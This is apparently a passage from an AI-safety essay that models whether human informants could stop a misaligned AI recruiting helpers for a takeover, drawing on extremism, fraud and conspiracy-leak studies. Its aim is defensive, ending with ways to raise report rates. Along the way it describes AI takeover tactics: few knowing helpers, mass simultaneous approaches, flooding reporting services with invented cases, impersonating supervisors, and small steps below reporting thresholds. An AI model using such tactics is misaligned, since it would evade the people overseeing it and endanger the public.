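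Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023), in *The Mobilization Puzzle*, studied 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2021. Plots whose members tried to recruit others were significantly less likely to succeed. Informants and bystander tips each reduced the likelihood of success by more than 90%. This figure may exaggerate the effect of tips, because a tip that led to an arrest is much more likely to appear in public records than one the police ignored. They also found that plotters with denser networks of contacts were more likely to succeed. Friends who already trust each other may be safer to recruit than the strangers an AI would begin with.

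Fraud is a better parallel for a hidden site, since it can go on for years and often looks like ordinary work. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. But the typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected, and frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months. Like them, the legal owner of an AI's hidden site would control the accounts and could dismiss people who asked questions.

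Fraudsters who worked in groups still did serious damage. Frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. These figures include only discovered frauds, so they may understate how well secret groups do.

People who notice warning signs often do nothing about them. *Top 5 Tips From the FBI*, published by the security news site HSToday, reports on a study of 150 cases of violent extremism. In 75% of them at least one bystander noticed warning signs, but in more than half of those cases the bystanders took no action. Being asked to join a plot is a clearer warning than a friend's odd behaviour, so more people might report an AI's request. But a message from a stranger is easy to dismiss as spam.

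### How long a group can keep a secret

Helpers can also reveal the plan after joining. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long groups of different sizes can keep a secret. He wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon have been exposed.

Let q be the chance that one member exposes the group in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. (Grimes calls this p, but it is unrelated to the share of people willing to help.) In a group of N people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is φ = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. If the group stays the same size, the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − e⁻ᵠᵗ.

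Grimes estimated q from three American scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came to light, and calculated q from that.

| Scandal | People | Years until exposure | Estimated q per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
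| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, a group of about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. For ten years, the limit would be about 1,250 people. If thirty people kept a secret for two years, the risk would be about 0.02% at the lowest rate and 1.5% at the highest. Taken at face value, Grimes's model implies that leaks are unlikely to expose the hidden site in case B.

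These rates are probably too low for people who know what they are hiding. Grimes deliberately overcounted conspirators to give conspiracy theories the best possible chance. His NSA figure is the agency's entire staff, and his FBI figure of 500 covers its forensic staff, though only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. With 28 people instead of 500, the same calculation gives a q of about 0.4% a year, eighteen times as high.

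In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) criticises Grimes for using the size of whole institutions. Hagen also points out a bias in the other direction, because the estimates come from three scandals that all became public, and so leave out groups that kept their secrets. We don't know how many such groups there are, so we can't tell which error is larger.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Before Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's surveillance in 2013, with documents to prove it, a telephone company technician and two NSA employees had already made related disclosures, with little effect. Critics of the Tuskegee study sent an editorial to two leading newspapers, and nothing happened. An unsupported story about an AI recruiting people could have just as little effect, particularly if the AI had been careful to leave the helper with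 no evidence.

Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim, and this point favours the AI more strongly. Once the AI had taken over, it wouldn't matter if everyone learned about its hidden site a week later.

The philosopher M. Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, objects that the people who exposed the three scandals were employees who came across something they thought was wrong, not conspirators. If that is typical, counting only knowing helpers underestimates an AI's risk of exposure, because a technician who knows nothing about the plan may find a document that reveals it.

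The model also contained a mathematical error. Grimes had applied the formula for a group of constant size to groups that shrink as members die. As a result, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with the integral of φ over the whole period, giving L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt). His results for groups of constant size didn't change, and he used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. One contributor to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) was surprised at how little the error seemed to trouble the author and the editor.

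Even the corrected formula treats φ as the expected number of leaks per year, although φ is a probability and can't exceed one. It therefore gives even a group of a billion people only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year. For a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, Grimes calculates that the chance of exposure would reach 95% after 3.7 years, but counting every expected leak gives 1.8 years. The difference is negligible for a group of thirty.

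### Estimates for the three cases

The combined chance is the chance of recruiting enough helpers multiplied by the chance that none of them leaks. The inputs below are illustrative. The leak rate is 1% per person per year, higher than any of Grimes's estimates because it applies only to people who know the purpose.

| Plan | p | r | Helpers to recruit | Chance of recruiting them | Chance after two years of possible leaks |
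|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: one errand | 30% | 0.1% | 1 | Over 99% | Over in a day |
| Case B: all thirty know the purpose | 5% | 0.5% | 30 | 6% | 3% |
| Case B: only five know | 5% | 0.5% | 5 | 62% | 56% |

Recruitment is hardly an obstacle in case A. Even if 10% of the people the AI approached made an effective report, the AI would have a 75% chance of finishing its errand before any such report. The plan could still fail for other reasons, such as a mistake in the AI's design.

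In case B, most of the difference comes from how many people must know. Thirty knowing helpers leave the AI with a 3% chance, because any of the thirty recruitments can go wrong and the group then has to keep quiet for 60 person-years. With five knowing helpers, there are only five recruitments that can go wrong, and the group has to keep quiet for only ten person-years.

The 56% figure holds only if the other 25 workers never discover the purpose. If each had a 0.2% chance per year of discovering it and getting somebody to act, the figure would fall to about 51%. If staff turnover meant that the AI had to recruit 42 knowing helpers over the two years instead of 30, its chance of recruiting enough would fall from 6% to about 2%.

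The estimates for case B depend heavily on p being ten times r. If it were 100 times r, the AI would have a 74% chance of recruiting thirty knowing helpers and a 95% chance of recruiting five. If p and r were equal, the chances would be about one in a billion for thirty and 3% for five. Nobody knows the ratio well enough to rule out either value. A p of 5% is also generous to the AI, since it means that one in twenty of the people it selects would knowingly help.

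In case C, there is no secret left to report. Informants can still tell governments where the AI's servers are or which managers are cooperating with it, but the outcome depends mainly on how many workers stay in their jobs and on who can use force to protect or shut down the sites.

Luck matters less when many people are involved. Suppose a power station has 500 workers and needs 300 to keep running. If each has an independent 50% chance of staying, the chance that enough stay is less than one in 100,000. If each has a 70% chance, enough will almost certainly stay. A few enthusiastic helpers would barely change either result. In reality, workers' choices would not be independent, because people would watch what their colleagues did. A walkout by one shift could empty the plant, and soldiers at the gate could have the same effect.

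### How the estimates could be wrong

The formula assumes that the AI approaches people one at a time and stops when it has enough helpers. It could instead approach hundreds at once and finish before anyone had acted on a report. This would work well for an errand that takes a day, but not for a site that has to stay hidden for two years. To gain thirty helpers at a p of 5%, the AI would have to approach about 600 people. With r at 0.5%, it should expect three effective reports, and the chance of getting none is about 5%.

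One effective report might also fail to stop the plan, for example if the police arrested a single helper and treated the case as an ordinary fraud. If it took two such reports to stop the AI, its chance of recruiting thirty helpers in case B would rise from 6% to 21%, and its chance of recruiting five from 62% to 90%. The authorities therefore gain a lot from recognising at the first report that an AI is behind the case.

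An AI that survives a failed attempt can try again. If its attempts were independent, ten with a 6% chance each would give it about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. But both sides would learn from each failure, so the chances would change from one attempt to the next. The AI would find out which offers people accept and which kinds of people report them, while humans would find out what its approaches look like. A widely publicised case could make millions of people more suspicious. If investigators traced the AI's servers, there might be no further attempts.

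People can also use AI to defend themselves. The student who warned the maintainer about an agent's malicious code had asked another AI to help him check it. Similar systems could spot the same offer going to many people, or help police sort through reports. But an attacking AI could flood a reporting service with thousands of invented cases, leaving investigators less time for each real one. A defensive system built on the same model as the attacker might also share the attacker's goals, or fall for the same arguments.

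### When the risk of exposure deters an AI

The calculations so far assume that the AI will attempt a takeover. An AI that plans rationally would first compare an attempt with what it could achieve without one. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value it places on the result of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. If P is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if P × S + (1 − P) × F is greater than B, which means P must be greater than (B − F) ÷ (S − F).

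Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing because humans would delete it, and continuing to work for humans is worth 50. It should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. The 56% in case B would be enough if everything else in the plan was sure to work. But if r doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the AI's chance would fall to 36%, and it would do better not to try. A moderate increase in r could therefore prevent the attempt.

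An AI with less to lose is harder to deter. If it expects humans to replace it next month, its peaceful alternative might be worth only 2, and then even the 3% chance in case B would justify an attempt. Giving an AI a better alternative raises the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt, as does making failure worse. An aversion to lying or to harming people would also count against an attempt by making even a successful takeover less attractive.

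Deterrence works only on an AI that cares about the results of its actions over a long enough period and estimates the risk correctly. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no use for a two-year plan, but it may also be indifferent to a punishment that comes next week. An overconfident AI might try despite terrible odds, and people could get hurt even if the attempt fails.

An AI that can take over easily by several routes has little reason to fear informants, since it could choose a route that doesn't need people. One that currently needs helpers might wait until robots can replace them. An AI might also seek a little more money or computing power at each opportunity, without ever deciding to take over the world. Each of these steps could be too small for anyone to report.

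### What would raise the effective report rate

Raising r requires more people to report approaches or the authorities to act on more of the reports. The second may be easier. If 10% of people reported an approach and the authorities acted on 25% of the reports instead of 5%, r would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. The AI's chance of recruiting five knowing helpers in case B would then fall from 62% to 13%.

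Informants first need to know where to report. An Australian study described by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found that people who worried about someone's extremism were unsure how, when and to whom they should report it. When some tried, one agency referred them to another until they became discouraged. The same could easily happen to people reporting an AI, since the police, the AI's developer and the platform that carried the message might each think the others were responsible. A single office that accepted these reports and forwarded them itself would reduce this problem. It could also notice when people in different cities had received the same offer.

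Letting people report in person would help. CREST reports that people wanted to speak to local police face to face about a possible extremist, so they could judge how seriously the officer took them. Many also wanted to hear what happened afterwards. Meeting in person is also safer when the suspect is an AI, because software could impersonate a telephone operator or intercept an online form.

ACFE found that 46% of people who reported workplace fraud through a formal channel used a web form, compared with 23% who telephoned. Organisations with a formal channel detected fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, although they may also have been better run in other ways. Of those who reported fraud outside the formal channels, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. Reporting a misaligned AI to a supervisor would be a mistake if the supervisor was already helping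 it, or if the AI was impersonating the supervisor in a chat. An organisation that runs powerful AI systems therefore needs at least one reporting channel that those systems can't read and that leads to someone outside the usual chain of command.

Training may make people more likely to report, but probably by less than ACFE claims. Of the employees who submitted a useful tip, 71% had received fraud training and 29% had not, so ACFE states that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit one. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so we would expect most tips to come from trained staff even if training had no effect. If we allow for this, trained employees were only about 20% more likely to submit a useful tip.

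The people who receive reports also need time and a procedure for checking them. Strom and colleagues interviewed police and intelligence staff who had no systematic way to review reports of suspicious activity. These staff tended to pass anything slightly suspicious to the next level up, and rarely learned what became of it. The researchers recommended scheduling follow-up on each report, checking that someone had done it, and giving priority to reports that are threatening, unusual, significant, credible and specific. A report of an AI's first approach might have none of these qualities, so analysts would need to compare weak reports with one another rather than discard them one by one.

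Protecting helpers who come forward promptly would remove one reason to stay silent, and paying them more than the AI does would encourage them to report it. Only 14% of the organisations in ACFE's study offered rewards to informants. Those organisations typically detected fraud after eight months, compared with 12 for the others, but their losses were only 7% lower.

An organisation can also measure part of r itself. For example, an organisation with 300 employees could send them all a realistic but harmless approach from an invented outsider and count how many report it. If 60 do, the reporting rate for that kind of approach is about 20%. It could then track how many of those 60 reports reach someone with the authority to act, and how long they take.
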